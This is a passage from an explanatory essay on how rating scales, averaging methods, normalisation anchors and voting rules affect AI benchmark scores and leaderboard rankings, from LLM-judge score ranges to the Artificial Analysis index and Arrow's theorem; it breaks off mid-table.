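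Changing the range of numbers a judge uses can also change its ratings. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rate the same answers by the same criteria on thirteen ranges, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and 0.74 to 1.48, then converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 100. The converted ratings would agree if changing the range were like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but 14.2% of them differed by more than 10 points from the rating on the 0-to-5 range. Differences this large were more common on benchmarks that call for judgment, such as writing (19.9%), than on benchmarks with checkable answers (11.8%). The average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 range and 88.3 on a range from 0.3 to 0.7.

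Some of this variation is probably noise. Using the range from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 28.8% of the Arena-Hard ratings by more than 10 points in one experiment and 13.8% in another. But noise can't explain the results for the range from 6.2 to 7.2, where an average of 81.5% of ratings moved that far. A likely reason is that the judge tends to stop at a round number, and a 7.0 on that range converts to only 80 out of 100. So averages from judges that used different ranges are not comparable, even after conversion. Two systems rated on the same range are easier to compare, because the same distortion affects both.

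The same problem arises when a judge compares two systems' answers directly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) scores a strong preference for system A's answer as 2, a slight preference as 1, and a tie as 0, with −1 and −2 for slight and strong preferences for B's. If A wins strongly on one item and loses slightly on two, the total is 0. A would be ahead if strong preferences were scored as 3 and −3, and B would be ahead if they were scored as 1.5 and −1.5.

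Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, criticise leaderboards for treating the gaps between judges' ratings as equal. They propose estimating the thresholds between ratings, the difficulty of each item and the severity of each judge from the data. This is better than assuming equal gaps, but the spacing of the thresholds, like that of latent ability, still depends on the assumed curve. Their results also don't show how much the spacing matters. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the corrected method ordered about a tenth of all pairs of models differently from a simple one (a rank correlation of 0.80), but the corrections were for the judge's biases, such as favouring longer answers and models from its own developer.

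### "20% better" and "half the errors"

A percentage improvement is meaningful only if the scale has a fixed zero point as well as meaningful intervals. Suppose a benchmark has 70 items, and a new version of a model solves 60 of them where the old one solved 50. The new version solves 20% more items, and it makes half as many errors, 10 instead of 20. Both comparisons correctly describe the same ten-item gain, but the first is measured from a score of zero and the second from a perfect score.

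The choice of zero matters most when people compare improvements. Suppose that on a 70-item benchmark, one model goes from 50 solved items to 60 and a second goes from 10 to 20. The second model improved more in percentage of successes gained, because it doubled its successes while the first increased its own by a fifth. The first model improved more in percentage of failures eliminated, because it halved its failures from 20 to 10 while the second cut its own by a sixth, from 60 to 50. Both models solved 10 more items and multiplied their odds of success by 2.4. If the items are multiple-choice questions with four options, zero could also be set at 17.5 items, the number that guessing would solve on average. Measured from there, the first model's gain is 31%.

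Someone who has to repair every failure by hand has good reason to prefer the error count, because the new version halves their work. For a general claim about ability, there is no reason to prefer either percentage, and it is clearer to say that the new version got 60 of 70 items right, up from 50.

Percentages are even less informative for judges' ratings, because these have no natural zero. If a judge numbers ten levels from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, a rise from 5 to 6 (20%) becomes a rise from 4 to 5 (25%).

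### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens listed the statistics permitted for each type of scale. His list excludes means for ordinal scales, and researchers have argued ever since about whether to follow it. In a recent debate in information retrieval, the study of search engines, Norbert Fuhr argued for applying Stevens's rules strictly and Tetsuya Sakai argued for a more lenient approach.

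Reciprocal rank is a common score for search engines. It is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if there is no relevant result. Ferrante and colleagues argue that scores like this are not on an interval scale, because their possible values are unequally spaced. They propose sorting the possible values and replacing each with its position. For an engine that returns four results, the values 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

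This can reverse a comparison. Suppose engine A ranks its first relevant result first for one query and fourth for another, while engine B ranks its first relevant result second for both. A has the higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.625 against 0.5. After the replacement, B has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. Neither engine dominates the other, so either order is consistent with the theorem.

Ferrante and colleagues replaced the values of seven common scores with equally spaced ones, using data from a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. On average, this changed 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly, with some significant differences disappearing and others appearing. The spacing of a score's values therefore matters a great deal in practice, but the experiment can't establish that equal spacing is right.

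Alistair Moffat argues that an interval scale doesn't need equally spaced values, only gaps in proportion to real differences in what it measures. In his view, if reciprocal rank matches how useful the results are to some group of users, it is already an interval scale for those users, and respacing its values distorts a good measurement. If it doesn't match, he thinks respacing is unlikely to help. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) quote and answer these objections in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*.

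Ferrante and colleagues reply that the formal theory requires equal steps and that Moffat overlooks the concept of meaningfulness. Under the theory, whenever one difference is larger than another, some object must mark off the smaller difference inside the larger one. With only a few possible values, this condition holds only if the values are equally spaced.

Moffat has the better argument about spacing. The condition helps to prove that comparisons of gaps determine an interval scale, but there are other ways to establish the gaps. For example, a tape measure can give the distances between three unevenly spaced trees. Moffat's argument still requires evidence about the size of the gaps, though. Reciprocal rank implies that moving the first relevant result from second place to first is worth three times as much as moving it from third to second, while the replacement implies that the two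 moves are worth the same. Measurement theory alone can't determine which is closer to the truth, but studies of people using search engines could.

Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon (2026), in *Characterizations of continuous adequate objective functions for ordinal or interval scaled data*, call it a fundamental principle that arbitrarily chosen units should never influence an analysis. Both sides could accept this principle, but they disagree about whether the spacing of a score is arbitrary.

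Moffat also borrows a phrase from a story the psychometrician Frederic Lord told in 1953. In it, a professor uses a machine to sell numbers for football shirts, and first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that the average of their numbers is far too low for a random draw. When the professor protests that football numbers are only labels, the statistician answers that numbers don't remember where they came from.

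The statistician is right that the average shirt number can be used to test whether the machine gave the first-year students a random selection. Renumbering all the shirts in the machine can change the average, but the conclusion about randomness survives. Similarly, researchers can use mean ratings to test whether the ratings of two AI systems come from the same distribution. To conclude that one system is better, they must also assume that the mean gives good and bad answers the right relative weight.

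Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson argued in 1993 that scale type depends on the question people ask as well as on the numbers. In their example, guests at a raffle received consecutively numbered tickets as they arrived. When ticket 126 won, guests could use the number to see whether they had won (a label), to see whether the winner had arrived after them (an order), or to estimate how many people had come (a count). This is a strong objection to forbidding a statistic for a whole type of data, but it doesn't affect the rescaling test, which applies to one claim at a time.

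### How much distortion would overturn a result

Requiring a claim to survive every increasing transformation may be too strict, because some transformations imply gaps that few people would believe, such as a gap from 9 to 10 that is a thousand times as large as the gap from 1 to 9. A less strict test is to ask how uneven the gaps would have to be to overturn a result, and whether gaps that uneven are plausible.

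In 2013 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang examined how rescaling reading test scores affects the gap between the average scores of Black and white children in American schools. The gap had appeared to widen in the first years of school. They found plausible order-preserving changes to the scores that greatly reduced this growth in one national survey and reversed it in another. In 2019 they argued that some order-preserving change could reverse almost any finding from happiness surveys.

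*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) calculates how much distortion such reversals require. It measures distortion as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring ratings, divided by the largest standard deviation possible. The result is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Squaring the ratings from 1 to 10 gives a distortion of 0.17.

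To find out which distortion values are plausible, the researchers asked about 1,100 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The same people then arranged the eleven ratings along a line so that the distances matched how they had used the scale. The average distortion was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how the data were cleaned, and few people had a distortion above 0.5. In a separate check, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height. The average heights at each rating implied a distortion of about 0.14.

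Kaiser and Lepinteur examined 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% could change sign under some increasing transformation, but only about 25% could do so with a distortion of at most 0.20. Bond and Lang's "virtually any" is higher than 60% partly because they also allow for differences between people who give the same rating. Almost none of the papers' main estimates that were significant at the 5% level changed sign within the plausible range. Effect sizes were much less stable. The effect of unemployment, divided by the effect of a one-unit rise in log income, ranged from about −2 to −5 under plausible distortions. A claim that unemployment lowers wellbeing is therefore much safer than a claim about how much extra income would make up for it.

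The same calculation works for an AI judge's ratings. For the steady and erratic systems above, the smallest distortion that makes their means equal is 0.125. It widens the gap between 8 and 9 to 1.875 points, narrows each of the five gaps between 3 and 8 to 0.75, and widens each of the other three to 1.125. People show more distortion than this on average, so a plausible distortion could erase the steady system's lead. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the plausible range comes from people rating their own lives. Researchers could find a range for an AI judge by asking it to rate things of known size, as in the check on height.

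A simpler method is to try a few distortions chosen in advance. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulates judges who become too harsh or too generous, or who avoid extreme ratings, and tests whether a method for combining their ratings still performs well. This approach can miss a distortion that would change the result, whereas a search for the smallest such distortion is designed to find it.

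*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in published studies with the best model available at the time of testing. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the median study's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by 4.07 points a year. Most of the studies (10,341 of 12,668) tested a model that scored below the best one. No increasing transformation of the index can change that count, because it depends only on the order of the models. The claim that the gap is growing depends on the spacing between scores, so a transformation that compressed the top of the index could shrink the later gaps. Researchers can check such a claim by repeating the analysis on other scales already in use.

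Gringras and Salahshoor therefore repeated the analysis with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings and with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The gap grew on both, by 28.8 points a year on the Elo scale. Switching indices is not a rescaling, because the indices use different evidence and don't always rank models in the same order. Their agreement is reassuring for that reason, but three scales are too few to rule out that the gap shrinks on some other reasonable one.

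Another result depended more on the choice of index. Some studies tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points on the Epoch index and 111.89 on the Elo scale, but zero on the Artificial Analysis index. The difference on the Epoch index had to be positive, because Gringras and Salahshoor included a study only if the other model scored higher on that index.

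## Averaging scores from several benchmarks

Most leaderboards combine several benchmarks into one number. The items within a benchmark share a scoring rule, but different benchmarks may use unrelated scales. One may report the percentage of software bugs a model fixed, and another its Elo rating for writing business reports. Anyone who adds those numbers decides how many Elo points a percentage point of fixed bugs is worth, usually without meaning to. Computer engineers argued about this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted a single figure for a machine's speed, and most of what they worked out applies to AI leaderboards.

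### Three computers, three winners

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Philip Fleming and John Wallace, 1986) gives an example with three computers and two programs. A common practice was to pick one machine as a reference, divide every running time by the reference machine's time on the same program, and take the arithmetic mean of the results. The table shows the running times, followed by the means for each choice of reference. Lower numbers mean faster machines.

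| Computer | Program 1 | Program 2 | Mean relative to X | Mean relative to Y | Mean relative to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.00 |

Each machine comes out fastest when it is the reference, so whoever chooses the reference also chooses the winner.

The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, avoids this. All three machines have the same geometric mean, √800 or about 28.3, and they tie no matter which one is the reference. Dividing every machine's time on a program by the same number divides all the geometric means by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

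Fleming and Wallace also proved that no other mean will do, given three requirements. Write f(a, b) for the mean of a and b. The mean of two equal numbers must be that number, so f(a, a) = a. The order of the programs must not matter, so f(a, b) = f(b, a). And the mean must respect multiplication:

f(ac, bd) = f(a, b) × f(c, d).

This last requirement ensures that people get the same answer whether they normalise before or after averaging. Multiplying f(a, b) by f(b, a) gives f(ab, ab), which equals ab. The two factors are equal, so the mean must be √(ab). The same argument works for n programs by multiplying n copies of the list, each shifted one place further than the last.

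### When a total has a meaning of its own

The proof is sound, but Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, rejected the requirement about multiplication. The faster computer is the one that finishes the same work sooner, so a summary of running times should be proportional to total time, with each program counted as often as people run it. Smith wrote that the geometric mean gives a consistent answer, "but it is consistently wrong", because it is not proportional to total time.

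Fleming and Wallace's own example shows that the geometric mean can rank machines differently from total running time. Suppose that six out of every ten runs are of program 1 and four are of program 2. Ten runs then take 280 units of time on X, 320 on Z and 380 on Y, so Y is the slowest. But the weighted geometric means are 26.4 for X, 30.3 for Z and 23.0 for Y, which makes Y the fastest. For people who want a normalised figure, Smith suggests adding up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total.

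The error can be large. *Choosing the Right Mean*, from a computer-architecture textbook, compares a machine that takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 on another with a machine that takes 10 and 100. The two machines have the same geometric mean, although the first takes 9.1 times as long to run both programs. They would be equally fast only for someone who ran the short program 100 times as often as the long one.

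Smith applied the same reasoning to speeds. The next table adds a third machine. The means are in millions of operations per second, assuming that each program performs 100 million arithmetic operations.

| Times on the two programs | Total time | Arithmetic mean speed | Geometric mean speed | Harmonic mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s and 1,000 s | 1,001 s | 50.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 s and 100 s | 110 s | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
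| 20 s and 20 s | 40 s | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

By the arithmetic mean, the machine in the top row is ten times as fast as the one in the bottom row, though it takes 25 times as long to do the work. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the n numbers. Here it equals total operations divided by total time, so it compares the machines correctly. It also gives the overall speed of a language model that writes one page at 100 tokens per second and another of equal length at 25. That speed is 40 tokens per second, while the arithmetic mean is 62.5.

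Smith's argument also explains why Fleming and Wallace's example has three winners. Dividing by a machine's times assumes a workload in which the two programs take equal shares of that machine's time. Y takes 10 units on program 1 and 80 on program 2, so with Y as the reference, the assumed workload has eight runs of program 1 for every run of program 2. That workload takes 160 units on Y, 200 on X and 340 on Z, which matches the table's ratios of 1.00, 1.25 and 2.13. All three results are therefore correct, but for different users. Z is fastest for people who use program 1 for less than half of their runs, X for those who use it for between half and 80%, and Y for those who use it for more than 80%. The arithmetic mean gave conflicting answers because nobody had specified the workload, and using the geometric mean doesn't specify it either.

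When the quantities share a unit that people care about, such as seconds, dollars or finished jobs, it is best to add them up, weighting each by how often it occurs. Average accuracy can be a total of this kind. If 70% of a company's customer requests are about refunds and 30% are technical, a system that resolves 90% of the refund requests and 50% of the technical ones resolves 78% of all requests. A product of scores can also be meaningful. If a job has two stages that succeed independently 90% and 50% of the time, the whole job succeeds 45% of the time.

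The geometric mean suits scores that have a real zero but unrelated units, when nobody knows how much a point on one benchmark is worth in points on another. Using it means treating a doubling of any score as equally valuable. Neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean is safe for scores that lack both a common unit and a real zero, such as ratings from judges who each chose their own scale.

Accuracy seems to have a real zero, but people could equally well count errors, and the geometric mean can rank systems differently depending on which they count. Suppose system A scores 90% on each of two benchmarks, and system B scores 98% and 80%. A has the higher geometric mean accuracy, 90.0% against 88.5%, but B has the lower geometric mean error rate, 6.3% against 10%. The arithmetic mean puts A ahead both ways, with 90% against 89% in accuracy and 10% against 11% in errors.

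### What independent units leave

Fleming and Wallace's result belongs to a family of theorems about merging measurements. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, state the version for ratio scales. Suppose each of n scores is positive and on its own ratio scale, so that anyone may change its unit without changing the others. The merged score must be on a ratio scale as well, and small changes in the scores must never make it jump. The only formulas that qualify have the form

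a × x₁^c₁ × x₂^c₂ × … × xₙ^cₙ,

where a is a positive constant and the exponents c₁ to cₙ act as weights. János Aczél and Fred Roberts surveyed formulas of this kind in *On the Possible Merging Functions* (1989). The economists Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark showed in 1997 that weighted products are also all that remains if only the *order* of the merged scores has to survive changes of unit, provided the order is continuous and a system that does better on everything ranks higher.

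A small example shows where the products come from. Suppose the rule says that scores of (1, 4) tie with scores of (2, 2). If a change of units doubles every score on the first benchmark and halves every score on the second, the two systems now have (2, 2) and (4, 1), and they must still tie. Repeating the change ties (4, 1) with (8, 0.5). A single tie therefore fixes the tradeoff between ratios of scores, and here doubling the first score always makes up for halving the second. On logarithmic axes, tied systems lie on parallel straight lines, and the slope gives the exponents.

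The theorem does not determine those exponents. Equal exponents give the geometric mean, but treating the benchmarks as equally important is a separate decision. If all the scores share one unit, many more formulas are allowed, including Smith's weighted totals. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) treats this case separately. If scores can be negative, the only rules that survive in Tsui and Weymark's result rank systems by their score on a single benchmark and ignore the rest. The same happens if people can change each benchmark's zero as well as its unit, a result closely related to Arrow's theorem on voting.

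Leaderboards that average unrelated benchmarks therefore have to tie the scales together somehow, and the usual way is to choose reference scores.

### Human and random scores as anchors

Research on agents that play Atari video games needed such a method, because a good score is about 20 points in one game and many thousands in another. The convention was to give each game a human-normalised score:

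(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

The normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human. If the game's designers had awarded ten times as many points, or had started every player with a bonus of 500, the raw scores of random play, the human and the system being tested would all have changed, but the system's normalised score would be the same. Normalised scores stay the same under any positive affine transformation of the points, even a different one for each game, which is not true of any average of raw scores.

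But the anchors, the random and human scores, now determine how much each game counts. The gap between two agents' normalised scores in a game is the gap between their raw scores divided by the distance from the random score to the human score, so a game counts for less if the human did well in it. Suppose random play scores 0 in each of two games. Agent A scores 150 in the first and 500 in the second, while agent B scores 50 and 1,400.

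| Human scores | A's normalised scores | A's mean | B's normalised scores | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 and 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 200 and 1,000 | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 and 1.40 | 0.83 |

B leads A in the second row, although both agents play exactly as they did in the first. The lead changes when the human's score in the first game reaches 111. A human anchor can easily move by that much. In *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind took their human scores from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

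The geometric mean would put A ahead with either anchor, at 274 to 265 in raw points. But it fails when an agent does worse than random play, because that agent's normalised score is then negative.

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, changed how researchers report these scores. They objected to ranking agents by the mean or median human-normalised score from a handful of training runs. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean, and the median would not change if an agent scored zero on nearly half the games. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. They also recommended plotting the share of runs that reaches each score.

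These methods deal with outliers and noise, but they start from normalised scores, so their results still depend on the anchors. In the top row of the table above, A stochastically dominates B, because its sorted scores of 0.50 and 1.50 match or beat B's 0.50 and 1.40. In the bottom row, neither dominates. Applying the same increasing transformation to every game's scores preserves dominance, but applying one to a single game's scores may not.

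Leaderboards for language models often use random guessing and a perfect score as anchors, as the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard did in 2024. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25%, so an accuracy of 62.5% becomes a score of 50. This stretches the multiple-choice scale by a third and can change which model leads. Suppose model A scores 75% on a four-option benchmark and 40% on one with open answers, while model B scores 65% and 52%. B has the higher mean accuracy, 58.5% against 57.5%, but after the correction A leads by 53.3 to 52.7. Chance is a better anchor than a games tester's score because it follows from the format of the questions, but using it doesn't justify treating a corrected point on one benchmark as equal to a point on the other.

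### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The current version of this index, 5.0.1, is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine benchmarks in four categories. Artificial Analysis gives each category a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Benchmarks and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
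| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Most of these scores are shares of tasks completed or questions answered, but AA-Briefcase, which sets tasks from long office projects, produces an Elo rating. To combine this rating with the other scores, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Ratings of 500 or below therefore count as zero, and ratings of 2,500 or above count as full marks.

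Those two anchors determine how much an Elo gain is worth on the index. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 to the normalised score, and 15% of that is 0.75 points on the index's 100-point scale. A model could gain as much by solving five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. If full marks were set at 1,500, the same 100 Elo points would be worth 1.5 index points, though the official weight would still be 15%. Readers can therefore tell little about a benchmark's influence from its percentage weight unless they also know the range over which its scores run. Artificial Analysis says it may change the anchors as models improve.

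Scoring rules within a benchmark matter in a similar way. GDP.pdf tests models on long professional documents and credits a task only if the answer meets all of its roughly 13 criteria. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 51% of tasks. At 90% it would pass about 25%, so a five-point difference in the rate of meeting individual criteria becomes a 26-point difference in the rate of passing tasks.

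The category weights noticeably change a model's total score. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, with a total of 26.0. Raising one category's weight to 40% and lowering the others to 20% would give a total between 23.4, with science at 40%, and 29.0, with knowledge work at 40%. Other models' totals would change too, so the ranking could change only where models have different strengths.

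Which model ranks first can depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was first in November and GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Fable 5.2 led on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, but an OpenAI model led on Terminal-Bench-Science. If that benchmark had enough weight, an OpenAI model would rank first.

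Changes between versions of the index show how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. The June 2026 version gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but the October version dropped it. When the October version launched, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, or soon will be able to) widened from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new figure may well be more informative, since 60% of the index now rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers can't train on. But a reader who saw only the two numbers might conclude that open-weight models had fallen further behind.

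Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, say that single composite scores hide "strong and rarely validated assumptions" about what the scores mean, but their results also support using such scores for broad comparisons. In data from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, benchmarks were more closely related than standard reporting assumes, and a statistical model with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark fitted well. If scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, any sensible weighting will rank a strong model above a weak one. The weights matter when models are close, and Hardy and colleagues found that gains on one benchmark can come with losses on another. A composite score is therefore a poor guide to differences of a point or two.

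### The AGI percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. An AI earns up to 10 percentage points in each domain and counts as an AGI if it earns all 100.

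| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and better in seven, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The claim that GPT-5 falls short of AGI also holds as long as every domain has some weight, because a system then reaches 100% only by getting full marks in everything. GPT-5's score of 57%, however, depends on how the domains are divided and weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to favour breadth, but the number of domains is also a choice. If storing and retrieving memories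 counted as one domain, and the resulting nine domains had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one domain make up for total failure in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90%. Fourati recalculates the scores with a family of means,

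((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

in which p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p = −1 the harmonic mean, and values of p approaching 0 the geometric mean. The lower p is, the more a weak domain drags down the result.

| Mean | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

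(Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58, where Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57.)

Fourati proposes the last row as the measure of AGI. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a product with a zero in it is zero, so its geometric mean should be 0. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result depends on the number chosen, and no test of GPT-5 could determine which number is right. With the domain scores in the table above, replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks gives 15%, and replacing it with one hundredth gives 39%.

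The geometric mean also depends heavily on how people divide up the domains. If storage and retrieval were a single domain with their combined weight and a score of 20%, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 0 to 49%, while its arithmetic mean would stay at 57%. Fourati applies the geometric mean to the parts of each domain, which lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19% because it scored zero on one part, adaptation. Fourati takes this as a sign that the original scores are inflated, but finer divisions produce more zeros. At the level of single questions, any model that got one wrong would have a geometric mean of 0.

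Fourati's other evidence is that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard its designers made the problems. In Fourati's data, the later GPT-5.1 scores 88.1% on one science benchmark and 1.0% on a set of contest mathematics problems.

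The underlying idea, that lacking one ability can make the others much less useful, is still plausible. If a job needs several abilities in turn, the chance of finishing it is roughly the product of the chances of succeeding at each step. Researchers could test the idea by checking which mean of the domain scores best predicts success at jobs that draw on many domains.

Fourati also compares four models on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro leads the other three on every benchmark except one for coding, where it trails by at most a point, so it comes first under almost any mean and any weights. The order of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends more on the choice of mean and weights. GPT-5.1 has the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2 against 56.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the higher geometric mean, 42.3 against 39.7. The order changes mainly because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer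 screens, on which GPT-5.1 scores 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36.2%. GPT-5.1 leads on both means if that benchmark is left out, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on both if it counts double.

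## Ranking by wins and places instead of scores

Leaderboards can avoid the problem of unrelated scales by using only each benchmark's ranking of the systems. The overall ranking then stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, even if each benchmark gets a different one. GPT-5.1's 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which pulled down its geometric mean, would count as one loss to Claude Sonnet 4.5, just as a one-point loss would.

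In 2022 Pierre Colombo and colleagues proposed ranking systems by place instead of score to deal with differences of scale between language benchmarks. They look for the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that differs from the benchmarks' own rankings on the order of the fewest pairs of systems. That same year, Mark Rofin and colleagues collected eight voting rules under the name Vote'n'Rank. Both groups treated benchmarks as voters and systems as candidates.

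### Four ways to count

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, take five benchmarks. They finish in the order A, B, C on three benchmarks and B, C, A on the other two. The table applies four common rules to these results.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Mean win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Majority comparison | Beats B and C, both 3–2 | Beats C 5–0 | Beats neither |
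| Median rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On each benchmark, the Borda count gives a system one point for every rival it beats, so first place among three earns 2 points and second place earns 1. Mean win rate is the share of these comparisons that a system wins, and it gives the same ranking as the Borda count if there are no ties or missing results. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, uses the Borda count (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, *Beyond Arrow*, 2026). The same count also arises when developers fit one reward model to many people's preferences.

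Majority comparison, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, ranks one system above another if it beats the other on more benchmarks than it loses on. A Condorcet winner is a system that beats every other system in this way. A system's median rank is the middle of its places across the benchmarks.

As with averages, the result under all four rules depends on how finely people divide the benchmarks. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, can count as one vote or as 57.

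### When a losing system changes the winner

Without C, A leads B by three benchmarks to two under every rule in the table. When C is added, B leads the Borda count by 7 to 6, although C does worse than B on every benchmark and A's and B's scores haven't changed. The claim that B ranks above A therefore survives rescaling but depends on whether C is included.

C has this effect because it finishes between B and A on the two benchmarks that B wins, so B gains two points on A each time. On the three that A wins, C comes last, so A gains only one point on B each time. The Borda count therefore brings back gaps between systems, and the size of each gap depends on how many other entrants fall inside it. A developer could exploit this by entering a slightly weaker version of its own model.

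Median rank has the same weakness. Suppose A beats B on two of three benchmarks, and then C and D enter, making the orders from best to worst ABCD, CDAB and BCDA. A's places are now 1, 3 and 4, and B's are 2, 4 and 1, so B has the better median. Adding systems can't change a majority comparison between A and B, because it uses only their results.

Such reversals are common in real data. Gordienko and colleagues used results from HELM, Stanford's suite of tests for language models, and averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, response time and answer length. On MMLU's questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but its response time fell between those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and adding it moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Adding one model caused such a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects.

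The trouble with majority comparison is that it can go round in a circle. These are the results for three models on MMLU's formal logic questions:

| Place | Accuracy | Response time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so ranking the models by how many of the three measures they win on produces a circle. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such circles among sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

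### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this kind has at least one such fault. Zhang and Hardt (2024) restate the theorem for leaderboards in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. With at least three systems and three benchmarks, no rule that uses only each benchmark's ranking of the systems can meet all the conditions below.

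| Condition | What it requires | A rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every possible combination of benchmark orders | Majority comparison, used only when no circle arises |
| Ordering | The result is a complete ranking without circles | Majority comparison, used always |
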